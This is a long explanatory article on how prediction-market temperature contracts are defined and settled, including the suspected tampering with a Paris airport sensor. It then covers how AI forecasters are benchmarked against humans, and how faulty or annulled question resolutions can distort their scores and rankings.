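A bet on tomorrow's high temperature must be settled using one final number, usually by the next morning, whereas an AI developer can rescore old forecasts whenever a better reanalysis appears. Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket offer these bets as contracts that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%.

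Kalshi says its weather and climate contracts are on track for $1.1 billion of trading a year, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026). With that much money involved, traders have good reason to find out exactly which temperature reading decides their bets.

### What the contract has to define

*NHIGH*, Kalshi's rules for its New York contract, defines the high as the maximum temperature for Central Park in the National Weather Service's Daily Climate Report. Kalshi used this source until August 2026.

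| Part of the definition | Kalshi's New York contract | How another choice could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Station | Central Park | An airport may be warmer or cooler |
| Averaging | The Weather Service's method | A brief peak counts for less in a longer average |
| Rounding | Whole degrees Fahrenheit | 86.6°F becomes 87°F |
| Hours | The Weather Service's climate day | A warm hour around midnight can belong to either day |
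| Source | The Daily Climate Report | Other reports from the same station can differ |
| Revisions | Count only until the contract expires | A later correction changes the climate record but not the payout |

The rules don't specify how the station averages its readings or when the day begins. Traders have to learn both from how the Weather Service compiles its report.

Even the station can be confusing. ForecastEx, a competing exchange, uses each city's main airport except in New York, where it uses Central Park, according to its affiliate Interactive Brokers. Kalshi's daily Chicago contract used Midway Airport, according to Crosier's *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026). But Kalshi's help page *Weather Markets* lists KORD, the code for O'Hare Airport, as the Chicago station for hourly contracts, so a trader who uses those contracts to judge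 the daily high may be relying on temperatures from the wrong airport.

Under the New York rules, Kalshi normally fixes the result at 7 or 8 a.m. after the Weather Service releases its report. It waits until 11 a.m. if the final high is lower than an earlier one or conflicts with the station's aviation reports. The deadline used to be 10 a.m., according to a version of Kalshi's *NHIGH* on the website of its US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, so there is now less time for routine corrections. If the report gives 87°F at the deadline and the Weather Service corrects it to 86°F that afternoon, traders who bet on 87°F keep their winnings.

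### 88, 87 or 86

Traders who follow a weather station online often see a different high from the one that settles their bets. Brown (2026), in *Nuances in the Calculations of Daily Temperature Market Values*, explains why with an invented day on which one station gives three different highs.

The thermometer takes a reading every ten seconds. The system averages the readings within each minute, then averages these one-minute values over five minutes. This prevents a puff of warm air from setting the day's high, since a jump of 5°F that lasts one minute raises the five-minute average by only 1°F. The official daily report gives the highest five-minute average, rounded to a whole degree, which is 87°F in the example.

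Airport stations also issue aviation reports, called METARs, which give the same five-minute average but only once an hour, usually at about 52 minutes past. The peak in Brown's example falls between two reports, so the highest hourly value is 86°F.

The Weather Service's online time series shows 88°F. The station converts its 87°F reading to 30.6°C and rounds that to 31°C before sending it. The Weather Service converts 31°C back to 87.8°F and rounds it to 88°F. The table shows these steps for nine temperatures.

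| Station's value | In Celsius | Rounded | Back in Fahrenheit | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86°F | 30.0°C | 30°C | 86.0°F | 86°F |
| 87°F | 30.6°C | 31°C | 87.8°F | 88°F |
| 88°F | 31.1°C | 31°C | 87.8°F | 88°F |
| 89°F | 31.7°C | 32°C | 89.6°F | 90°F |
| 90°F | 32.2°C | 32°C | 89.6°F | 90°F |
| 91°F | 32.8°C | 33°C | 91.4°F | 91°F |
| 92°F | 33.3°C | 33°C | 91.4°F | 91°F |
| 93°F | 33.9°C | 34°C | 93.2°F | 93°F |
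| 94°F | 34.4°C | 34°C | 93.2°F | 93°F |

The pattern repeats every nine degrees, with the display right for five values, a degree too high for two and a degree too low for two. It can never show 87°F, even when that is the official high. A displayed 86°F is unambiguous because no other whole Fahrenheit value rounds to 30°C. METARs largely avoid the problem because they give tenths of a degree Celsius, which is precise enough to recover the original Fahrenheit value.

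A one-degree error can make a losing bet look like a winning one. One of Kalshi's contracts for June 8, 2026 paid if the high in Central Park was 72–73°F. The contract would have lost if the official high was 74°F, but after the two conversions that high would appear online as 73°F. Solflare's *Highest temperature in NYC on Jun 8, 2026* reproduces the rules, which include a warning to traders about rounding and conversion in preliminary Weather Service figures.

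Brown wrote the article for Interactive Brokers, whose affiliate runs temperature markets. The rounding arithmetic is correct, but the averaging steps come from Brown's account, and a commenter on the article believed that the system also rounds each one-minute average to a whole degree, which could change the high. If three of the five one-minute averages are 86.6°F and two are 86.0°F, the five-minute average is 86.4°F, which rounds to 86°F. Rounding each minute first gives three values of 87°F and two of 86°F, which average 86.6°F and round to 87°F.

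Another reader objected that METARs also carry coded six-hour and 24-hour highs, which would include a peak between hourly reports. Kalshi's rules support the objection, since Kalshi uses those highs to check the daily report. The 86°F therefore comes from reading only the hourly temperatures.

According to Brown, exchanges settle contracts on both the daily report and the hourly METARs. Suppose a trader gives an 80% chance to a high of at least 87°F on Brown's invented day. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the daily report decides the result and 0.64 if the hourly reports do. A third reader complained that a contract about the temperature at a station had settled on the figure from Weather Underground, a weather website, and suggested that the contract should have been about what the website would report.

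### The official day in summer

The Weather Service's climate reports use local standard time all year. During daylight saving time, the official day therefore runs from 1:00 a.m. to 12:59 a.m. the next day by local clocks. This keeps every day 24 hours long, instead of 23 when the clocks go forward and 25 when they go back. It also makes summer days comparable with those from years or places without daylight saving time.

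Suppose it is still 82°F in New York at 12:30 a.m. on July 2. A storm then cools the city, and the temperature stays at or below 76°F from 1:00 a.m. until the following night. The official high for July 2 is 76°F, because the 82°F reading counts toward July 1. Someone who checked a weather app for the highest temperature since midnight would say 82°F.

Bickel and Kim had to make the same one-hour shift when they matched The Weather Channel's rain forecasts to hourly records. Kalshi's New York rules end trading at 11:59 p.m. Eastern time, so in summer trading stops an hour before the official day ends.

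### A new source for the same question

In August 2026, Kalshi replaced the National Weather Service with The Weather Company as the source for its daily temperature contracts. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that notes on the New York market gave August 14 as the starting date. Kalshi's help page still says that daily contracts settle on the National Weather Service's report, though it also tells traders to check each market's rules. A trader who relied on the page's statement about the source would forecast the wrong source's temperature reading.

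The New York contract's title, "Highest temperature in New York City today", is the same whatever the data source, but the event it refers to may depend on the source. The Weather Company says its values may come from one official station or from several observation sources. If it passes on the Central Park reading, the event is nearly the same. If it combines Central Park with other stations, the contract is about an estimate of the city's temperature. That estimate may be closer to what residents mean by the high in New York, but it can't be checked against one thermometer.

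Kalshi's rules also let it name a new source after trading has begun if something happens that could affect the reliability of the old one. This protects traders from a broken station, but it can mean their contract is on a different event from the one they priced.

The Weather Company shows Kalshi's probabilities on its website and app, and may earn a fee when readers open accounts through its links. This gives it some commercial interest in more trading, but no reason to prefer one result over another.

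A single city station is also a poor match for many people who use these contracts as insurance. Kalshi says farmers buy contracts that pay out in heat waves, but a contract tied to a distant station can pay nothing when the farm is hot. Contracts on smaller areas would match local weather better, and CDC Gaming's *Kalshi goes hyperlocal with on-demand weather and concert cancellation trades* (2026) reports that users will be able to request them for areas as small as a square kilometre. But most areas that small have no official station, so the result would usually have to come from an estimate or a private instrument, which might be less reliable.

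### Markets against public forecasts

Crosier compared Kalshi's prices with six public forecasts of the next day's high. The data cover 7,590 city-days (one city on one day) in New York, Chicago, Miami, Austin, Philadelphia, Denver and Los Angeles. The data end on August 12, 2026, so that every contract in the study settled on the Weather Service's report.

Each day's contracts divide the possible highs into ranges, and Crosier uses their prices as probabilities to calculate an average. If the market gives 20% to 80–81°F, 50% to 82–83°F and 30% to 84–85°F, its forecast is

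0.2 × 80.5 + 0.5 × 82.5 + 0.3 × 84.5 = 82.7°F.

The table gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) in degrees Fahrenheit. The National Blend of Models, the Weather Service's calibrated combination of many weather models, was the best public forecast. LAMP is a statistical forecast that uses recent station observations.

| Forecast | First hour of trading, the day before | Evening before | Morning of the day |
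|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 2.44 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| National Blend of Models | 2.70 | 2.45 | 2.12 |
| LAMP, corrected for bias | 2.83 | 2.63 | 2.19 |
| Official Weather Service forecast | 2.83 | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| Weighted combination of all six | 2.45 | 2.25 | 1.90 |
| Market, on days with a combination | 2.38 | 2.16 | 1.84 |

The market's error was about 10% lower than the National Blend's in the first hour. Crosier excluded 14% of observations because of thin trading or inconsistent prices, and including them reduces the difference to 8%. The market beat the National Blend in every city except Miami, where temperatures vary little and the public forecast was already good.

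The comparison mixes two different events, which Crosier tries to correct for. Kalshi's contracts settle on the high for the whole day, but three of the six public products, including the National Blend, forecast only the daytime high. On about 350 city-days (4.6%), the high fell outside the daytime window. This can happen when a cold front arrives in the early morning. If it is 50°F just after midnight and the afternoon high is 38°F, a daytime forecast of 38°F is exactly right, but the contract settles on 50°F.

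Crosier fills in the missing hours with public information. The completed forecast is the highest of the daytime forecast, LAMP's hourly forecasts for the remaining night hours and, once the day has begun, the highest temperature recorded since midnight. If LAMP had forecast 49°F for just after midnight in the example, the completed forecast would be 49°F, and the error would fall from 12°F to 1°F.

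The correction matters even though it affects only 4.6% of days. Suppose that without it the daytime forecasts would have been 5°F lower on those days, and that the completed forecasts were right on average. Leaving the mismatch in would add 0.046 × 25 = 1.15 to the National Blend's mean squared error, raising its root-mean-square error from 2.70°F to about 2.9°F and making the market's lead look almost twice as large.

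Crosier also reports that dropping those days leaves the results unchanged, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible, because the days are few and the correction should already have removed their largest errors. Keeping the days is fairer, since nobody knows for certain the day before whether the high will occur at night. Traders have to allow for an overnight high every day, and dropping the days when one occurred would score the market only on days when that allowance wasn't needed.

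Some doubt remains about the winter results. The market's lead was largest in Philadelphia, Chicago and New York in winter, when forecasters have to time the arrival of cold fronts. The high is also likely to occur outside daytime hours in those conditions, so any remaining mismatch would probably affect these results most. Results by city that exclude days with an overnight high would settle this.

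Crosier attributes the market's lead to information that traders have and public forecasts lack. Part of the lead could instead come from traders predicting the exact number that settles the contract, which reflects the quirks of its station. The weighted combination of forecasts partly tests this because Crosier fitted it to past settled highs, and the market beat it by only 3.1% in the first hour. But a simple average of the same forecasts had a slightly lower error, 2.43°F, so most of the combination's improvement over the National Blend probably came from pooling forecasts rather than from fitting them to settled highs.

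Rounding to whole degrees has almost no effect on these comparisons. It adds about 0.08 to the mean squared error, which raises an error of 2.44°F by roughly 0.02°F. But it can change who gets paid on a contract for a two-degree range.

### Why the highest hourly forecast is too low

The data Crosier used had no daily high for LAMP or for two of the weather models, the American HRRR and ECMWF's, so he took the highest hourly temperature from each. This figure is systematically below the official high, for three reasons.

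The highest hourly forecast can be lower than the expected high for the day, because each hourly forecast is an average of the temperatures that could occur in that hour, and the warmest hour is uncertain. Suppose the temperatures at 2 p.m. and 3 p.m. are each equally likely to be 80°F or 84°F, independently of each other. Both hourly forecasts are 82°F. But at least one of the hours will reach 84°F three times out of four, so the expected high is 0.75 × 84 + 0.25 × 80 = 83°F. The Weather Channel's highest hourly chance of rain understated the chance for the whole day for a similar reason.

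The official high can also fall between hours, as it did in Brown's example. HRRR and ECMWF's model both predict an average over a grid cell, which can miss local conditions at the station. LAMP predicts the temperature at the station itself, so only the first two reasons apply to it.

Depending on the city, the hourly highs were too low by up to about 2°F for HRRR, 1–2°F for LAMP and 1–5°F for ECMWF's model. Crosier corrected each forecast using its average error at that station over the previous 365 days. This removes the average gap, but the gap is probably larger on days when the timing of the peak is uncertain. So some of the error in the corrected forecasts may still come from using hourly temperatures to predict a daily maximum.

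The completed forecasts for the National Blend and the other two daytime products may have a little of the same bias, because each is also the highest of several separate forecasts.

### The Paris airport sensor

Polymarket's contracts on the high temperature in Paris used a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. Euronews (2026) reports that the contracts depended on a single sensor that Météo-France, the French weather service, operated near the airport perimeter. In April 2026 the station recorded two sudden evening rises in temperature, and traders who had bet on unexpectedly warm highs made large profits.

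The temperature was about 18°C on the afternoon of April 6, jumped to 22°C at around 7 p.m. and then fell again. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that a Polymarket user won $14,000 by betting on 22°C. Euronews puts a user's profit that day at almost €30,000.

On April 15, the temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall. It then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while humidity dropped abruptly, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Bettors wagered about $1.4 million on the contracts for the two days, and each day's total was more than double the usual volume for Paris.

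NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader staked $119 on April 15 and made a profit of $21,398. Insurance Journal describes the bet as being against a high of 18°C, while Kennedy and colleagues describe it as being on 22°C. Either way, if the whole stake went on winning contracts, the trader paid about half a cent per dollar of payout, which implies a market probability of about 0.5%.

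The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the rise. Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police, alleging tampering with an automated data processing system, and told DL News that it had relied on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor data. People on weather forums suggested a hairdryer or a lighter, but nobody has confirmed either. On August 31, Claims Journal reported that the investigation was still under way. The published reports don't establish who caused the readings or whether the winning traders were involved.

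Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to Le Bourget Airport on April 19. The contracts no longer used the suspect sensor, but they still depended on readings from one airport.

A contract on the highest temperature at a named airport, according to a named source, passes the clairvoyance test. But if someone heated the sensor on April 15, a forecaster who gave a 99% chance to a high below 20°C was right about the weather and still got a Brier score of 0.98 instead of 0.0001. If the contract is instead about the highest temperature the sensor records, the payout was correct, but it was partly a bet on whether anyone would interfere with the sensor.

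Ferro's correction for faulty records wouldn't help here, because its usual form assumes that errors are equally likely whatever the forecast was, and tampering is most profitable when the market is almost certain of the outcome. The April 15 trader's profit was about 180 times the stake, while a successful bet at even odds would have made a profit equal to the stake.

Kalshi's check of the daily report against METARs probably wouldn't have caught a heated sensor either, because both come from the same instrument. The Weather Company's screening is more promising because it compares readings with nearby stations and weather models. It would probably have flagged a 5°C rise that no other station recorded. But thunderstorms and sea breezes can also cause sharp local changes, and a screen that rejects too many of those readings would replace real highs with estimates.

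## AI forecasters tested on written questions about world events

Questions about politics, law or business usually require a person or an AI system to read the wording, look for evidence and decide yes or no, whereas a temperature contract is settled by a thermometer reading. Researchers now score AI forecasters on thousands of these written questions, and the best systems are so close to the best humans that a few doubtful decisions can change their ranking.

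### Where the questions and answers come from

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has two kinds of questions (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). Market questions come from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar sites. Dataset questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date, come from templates.

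For market questions, the benchmark uses the market site's resolution as the correct answer. For dataset questions, it uses the latest version of the data, so an answer can change long after the forecast if the compilers learn of more protests. By contrast, late corrections don't affect Kalshi's temperature contracts.

The original design also scores forecasts on unresolved market questions, using the squared difference between the forecast and the crowd's latest probability. If the crowd's probability is 60%, a forecast of 90% receives a penalty of 0.09, although the penalty will be only 0.01 if the event happens. Karger and colleagues argue that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the deadline approaches. Until the crowd's forecast becomes accurate, a forecaster who knows better than the crowd scores worse than one who copies it.

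Metaculus is a forecasting site whose staff approve the questions and decide how they resolve. It also runs tournaments for AI forecasters, or bots. In spring 2026, it gave 173 bots 90 minutes to answer each of 327 questions. Ten human professionals with excellent records on the site, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 100 of the same questions. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

Metaculus can cancel a question by resolving it as "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, or as "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the question is vague. Forecasters get no score in either case. In the spring tournament, Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions, or 9%.

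### Level with the best human forecasters

AI forecasters now roughly match the best humans on questions like these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

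On Metaculus, bots have almost closed the gap with Pro forecasters in about a year. The site compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of Pros. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros' probability. The bots averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Metaculus's Ben Wilson (2026) reports a latest score of −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

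The ForecastBench comparison is less direct, because the superforecasters last made forecasts for it in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

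Both sides could also use market probabilities. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's probability from ten days before the deadline. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market's probability on the deadline itself, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A market probability also reflects how traders expect the site to interpret its rules, so a forecaster who stays close to it benefits from some of that knowledge without having to work it out.

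### Questions written and resolved by AI agents

Separating forecasters this close in skill takes many questions, and people are slow to write and resolve them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave both jobs to AI agents that can search the web. The researchers work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters.

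Question generation began with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. One agent proposed up to seven questions from each text, and another added precise criteria. Further agents then rated the 14,073 resulting questions. A question was kept only if it received the top rating for quality, for lack of ambiguity and for whether another agent could resolve it. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, with deadlines between October and December 2025.

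In January 2026, three agents that used Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answer to each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, and a fourth agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, decided those. The system recorded 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled five.

The fourth agent made all five annulments. The three Gemini agents would have annulled none, so a faulty question could be annulled only if they disagreed about it. Two of the three had identical instructions but gave different answers to 70 questions, or nearly one in 20.

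An expert forecaster then checked a random 100 questions by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. The system had wrongly recorded one yes and one no. It had also given an answer to two questions that it should have annulled. The expert would have annulled three questions in all, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the named sources didn't publish the figure.

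From those three cases, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions should have been annulled, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. That would mean about 58 of the 1,499 questions, whereas the system annulled five.

The comparison with Metaculus is weak evidence that the agents write better questions. The 95% interval for the agents' 3.9% runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus figure. All the agents' questions had deadlines within about three months, while some Metaculus questions are about the distant future, which leaves more time for their assumptions to fail. Only one expert checked each of the agents' questions, while many forecasters look for faults in a Metaculus question because their scores depend on it.

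### No search results and a changed web page

One question the Gemini agents got wrong was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five people or entities related to Venezuela to its main list, under either of two executive orders, between October 15 and December 31, 2025. The agents found no search results suggesting this had happened and treated that as evidence that it hadn't. The reliable method was to search the office's own database, but most current agents have trouble with websites that require filling in a form.

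A lack of news is good evidence that some events did not happen. If the United States had attacked Greenland, an agent would find reports within seconds. But few journalists count how many names the Treasury adds under a particular order. The less attention an event gets, the more likely an agent is to record "no" even if it happened.

When a record leaves out events that happened, a calibrated forecaster's probabilities look too high. Metaculus warns its question writers about this problem, since a question that takes a lot of research to resolve as yes is biased towards resolving as no.

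The AI forecasts' main fault was that they overestimated how often events would happen, and missed events don't explain this. The models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved as yes. For even the lowest average to match the share of yes answers, about 117 of the recorded "no" answers would have to be wrong, and the expert found one wrong in 100. Many questions asked whether a large institution would do something within three months of announcing it, and the answer was almost always no.

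For another question, the evidence existed but may have changed. The question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from a road safety programme on its web pages between October 15 and December 31. Gemini 3 Pro looked at the page as it stood in January, saw a "last updated" date inside the period and answered from that. Claude Opus 4.5, depending on its instructions, either recognised that the current page couldn't settle the question or found copies from the right period in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

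The defined event concerns the page in autumn, but the recorded event is what an agent saw in January. Gemini's shortcut may still often give the right answer, because if the date covers every change to the page, any awards visible in January were there before the deadline. But the date may not cover a linked table, and if the page showed no awards in January, the department could still have posted a list in November and later removed it.

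### How much the wrong answers matter

Suppose a forecaster gives probability p to what actually happened. The Brier score for that forecast should be (1 − p)². If the resolver records the opposite outcome, the score becomes p², so the error adds

p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1.

If a question is wrongly resolved against a forecast of p = 0.9, the forecast's score rises by 0.8. If 2% of the outcomes are wrong in this way, the average score rises by 0.016. That is slightly more than the 0.015 gap between the two best models, Gemini 3 Pro (0.134) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (0.149).

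The 0.016 estimate is a little too high because it assumes more confidence than these models had. A Brier score of 0.134 is possible only if the average probability on the recorded outcome is between 63% and 87%, so recording 2% of outcomes wrongly would change the score by roughly 0.005 to 0.015. Even so, the absolute scores are not accurate to three decimal places.

The ranking is more reliable than the scores because both models answered the same questions and were affected by the same errors. The table shows one question on which the better model assigned a 90% probability to the actual outcome and the weaker model assigned 85%.

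| Recorded outcome | Better model's score | Weaker model's score | Better model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0100 | 0.0225 | +0.0125 |
| Wrong | 0.8100 | 0.7225 | −0.0875 |

The better model might give the true outcome a probability five percentage points higher, on average, than the other model does. Recording the wrong outcome for a question would then change its lead on that question by an average of 0.1, twice the difference between the two probabilities. If 2% of outcomes are wrong at random, its expected lead shrinks by only 0.002, so a lead of 0.015 would fall to about 0.013.

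It might not hold if the errors consistently favour one model. A lead of 0.015 per question adds up to 22.4 points over the 1,494 scored questions. The next table shows how many wrong outcomes could produce the whole lead if they all favoured the leader.

| Difference between the models' probabilities on those questions | Wrong outcomes needed | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 113 | 7.6% |
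| 25 percentage points | 45 | 3.0% |
| 50 percentage points | 23 | 1.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro was both the top forecaster and the main resolver, which gives some reason to suspect such a bias. If it tends to underestimate how often obscure official actions happen, it will forecast low probabilities for them and also resolve them as "no". When one of these actions did happen, the two errors would match, and the score would count the forecast as a success.

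The order of the top two is probably still right. The bias would have to be extreme to account for the whole lead. Nearly every wrong outcome would have to fall on a question where the two models strongly disagreed, and every such error would have to favor Gemini 3 Pro. The two models also worked from the same research, which GPT-5 had gathered. Two older Gemini models came last, although they may share some of the same tendencies.

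Bosse and colleagues also tested the ranking by drawing 10,000 random samples from the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro came first in all of them. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of questions. Resampling can't detect biased resolution, because each question keeps its recorded outcome, right or wrong, in every sample. Resolving the questions again with another company's model would be a better check for bias.

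A smaller result from the same study is less certain. When Gemini 3 Pro also received forecasts on several related sub-questions, its score on 500 questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Summed over all 500 questions, the improvement is 4.5 points, so five wrongly recorded outcomes could account for it if the two sets of forecasts differed by 50 percentage points on those five questions. The improvement appeared in 94.4% of random samples. The extra research was also done two days later, when more was known.

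Metaculus's logarithmic score is much more sensitive to a single error. Suppose the bots give 99% to an event, the Pros give 95%, and it happens. The bots gain 4 points. If Metaculus wrongly resolved the question as no, they would lose 161. Over the 99 questions that counted in the spring comparison, that one error would move the average by 1.67 points, more than the 1.25 by which the Pros won. Such an error could therefore change which team came out ahead, though the Pros' lead wasn't statistically significant to begin with.

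### A suit and an invasion

In 2025 Polymarket ran a contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket with matching trousers. Several news organisations called it a suit, but others disagreed. Under the rules, the outcome depended on a consensus of credible reporting. After a dispute, the holders of a cryptocurrency token, who vote on contested Polymarket outcomes, decided the answer was no. People had traded more than $200 million on the question.

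The ambiguity here came entirely from the vague criterion, since everyone could see the photographs and more of them wouldn't have helped. After the summit, the only thing left to forecast was how the token holders would vote.

Such a resolution becomes a label when a benchmark or training set copies it. ForecastBench scores forecasts against Polymarket's resolutions. If it included this question, a forecaster who gave 90% because Zelenskyy was likely to dress formally would get a Brier score of 0.81. One who gave 20% because he never wore suits would get a better score, 0.04, despite being wrong about what he would wear.

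In a small sample, one such label can decide a comparison. By August 2026, 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024 had resolved. According to Dominus, their Brier score on these was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. One disputed resolution could account for that entire lead if the superforecasters and the market had differed by 50 percentage points on the question, or for a fifth of the lead if they had differed by 10 points.

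A contract's rules can also be narrower than the wording of its title, as in a dispute on Polymarket in January 2026. The contract was on whether the United States would invade Venezuela, and its rules required a military offensive intended to establish control over Venezuelan territory. US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him out of the country, but Polymarket said that the raid alone didn't qualify. Someone who forecast an invasion in the everyday sense was therefore predicting a different event from the one that decided the payout.

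FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* calls this kind of "resolution drama" endemic on Polymarket and Kalshi. Forecasters can partly protect themselves by reading the rules. Metaculus gives its own bots the resolution criteria and fine print along with each question's title. But when Metaculus asked bot makers what others should learn from their experience, a common answer was that edge cases in the criteria cause catastrophic misses.

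For training, the pattern of labeling errors matters more than their number. If a few labels are wrong at random, a model trained on a proper score learns to be slightly less confident. If a resolver regularly marks obscure official actions as "no", the model can learn to forecast "no" for them with confidence. Its score would then improve on a test set labeled by the same resolver, and only an independent check of the outcomes would reveal that it had become worse at predicting what officials do.

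### The questions that annulment removes

Annulling every doubtful question changes which forecasts count. One of the 1,499 questions was whether the US border agency would report at least 800 pounds of fentanyl seized in November 2025. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 85% on each of 100 questions like this. On 85 of them the agency publishes a figure that meets the threshold, on five it publishes a lower one, and on ten a government shutdown prevents it from publishing anything.

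If the scorer counts the ten questions as "no" because the agency didn't report the amount, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. If the scorer annuls them, 85 of the remaining 90 questions resolve "yes", or 94%, and the forecaster looks underconfident. A rival who never considered a shutdown and said 94% every time would then look perfectly calibrated.

Annulment also changes the best forecast. Suppose a question has a 60% chance of resolving yes, a 20% chance of resolving no and a 20% chance of being annulled. Only the first two outcomes produce a score, so the best forecast is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. Anyone who reads the 75% as the chance of the event will overestimate it.

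In the extreme case, a question can only resolve as "yes" or be annulled, so a forecaster scores best by predicting 100%, however unlikely the event is. Metaculus warns that questions with no clear way to resolve as "no" create a bias and bad incentives.

Annulments can fall unevenly too. Of the 30 questions that Metaculus dropped in spring, 29 were among the 227 that only the bots answered, and one was among the 100 that the Pros also answered. Metaculus chose the Pros' questions at random, apart from some scheduling constraints, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. This may be because the Pros had three days and a comment section, so they could point out faults while there was still time to clarify the question.

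Questions can also drop out because they haven't resolved yet. Researchers often test a model on past questions, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* how leaving out the unresolved ones can give away the answer. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model with access to the test date, 2025, can infer that the answer is no, because the question could not have resolved yes before 2026. In one dataset they examined, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

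Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test. Bosse and colleagues' questions meet this condition because their deadlines had all passed before the agents resolved them. A benchmark that scores market questions as they resolve doesn't meet it, because a question about whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve as yes early but usually can't resolve as no until 2030.

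A scorer who doesn't want to annul a doubtful question can score it both ways and report whether the ranking changes. Bosse and colleagues would naturally start with the 131 questions on which the agents disagreed. Dropping those questions would be less informative, because disagreement is probably most common on obscure official actions, and the test would lose many of its hardest questions.

### Precise wording and useful questions

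The usual remedy for disputes is more precise wording, but this can make the defined event differ from the one people want to know about. The sanctions question named two executive orders, one on terrorism and one on the drug trade. If the Treasury had added fifty Venezuelan officials under the order that deals with Venezuela, the answer would still have been no. A company that wanted to know whether sanctions were about to tighten would have learned little from a good forecast on this question.

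Metaculus calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question and prefers to ask for the country's score in a future edition of the Freedom in the World report. The score will be a definite number, but it measures political freedom, which a country can lose without collapsing.

Questions written from news reports after the event can be so specific that they reveal the answer, because a question writer would hardly think of such details unless the event had happened. Paleka and colleagues quote one about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. They estimate, subjectively, that more than 90% of the questions in its dataset are ones nobody would have asked in advance. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

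When rules are precise, forecasters can also gain points through skill at reading them. Some Metaculus questions ask for a count, such as the number of aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, but originally allowed any decimal value as a forecast. Bots could raise their scores by putting all their probability on whole numbers, without knowing anything more about Airbus. This was impractical for human forecasters, who had to draw their forecasts on a screen. Metaculus now converts these questions to a whole-number format when it finds them.

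Dataset questions avoid most disputes over wording, but the Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like judgment. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions first, and the institute suggests that language models have an advantage there because the work is largely looking up data and calculating past frequencies. Market questions more often concern new, one-off events, and question writers are most likely to leave a case out of the rules for such events.

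For its most important questions, Metaculus sometimes names a person or a small group in advance to decide the answer. The question can then keep a broad word such as "invade" and is less likely to be annulled. But forecasters have to predict the judge's opinion as well as the event, and two judges might decide the same case differently. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that users can now put their own question to an AI forecaster and get an answer about as good as a top human's, without relying on a market's general-interest questions and resolution criteria. Users can therefore ask about the event that matters to them, but they still need a written criterion to judge the forecaster's accuracy later.

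## Language models' confidence in answers to ambiguous questions

Forecasting questions usually come with written resolution criteria, but most questions people ask language models don't. "What is the most common type of rock in Earth's crust?" has two defensible answers, granite for the continents and mafic rock (dark rock such as basalt) for the ocean floor. A model that answers "granite" is right about the continents but will be marked wrong if the answer key lists only mafic rock.

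The question comes from AmbigQA, a dataset that Min and colleagues built in 2020 from real search queries. They found that more than half of the queries were ambiguous and listed an answer for each reading.

A model's stated confidence is also ambiguous. "90% sure" may mean that the answer is true under the model's own interpretation of the question, that it will match the answer key, or that the model would give the same answer again. Many people in Eugene similarly misunderstood which event a "30% chance of rain" referred to, although they understood the number.

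### Where the number comes from

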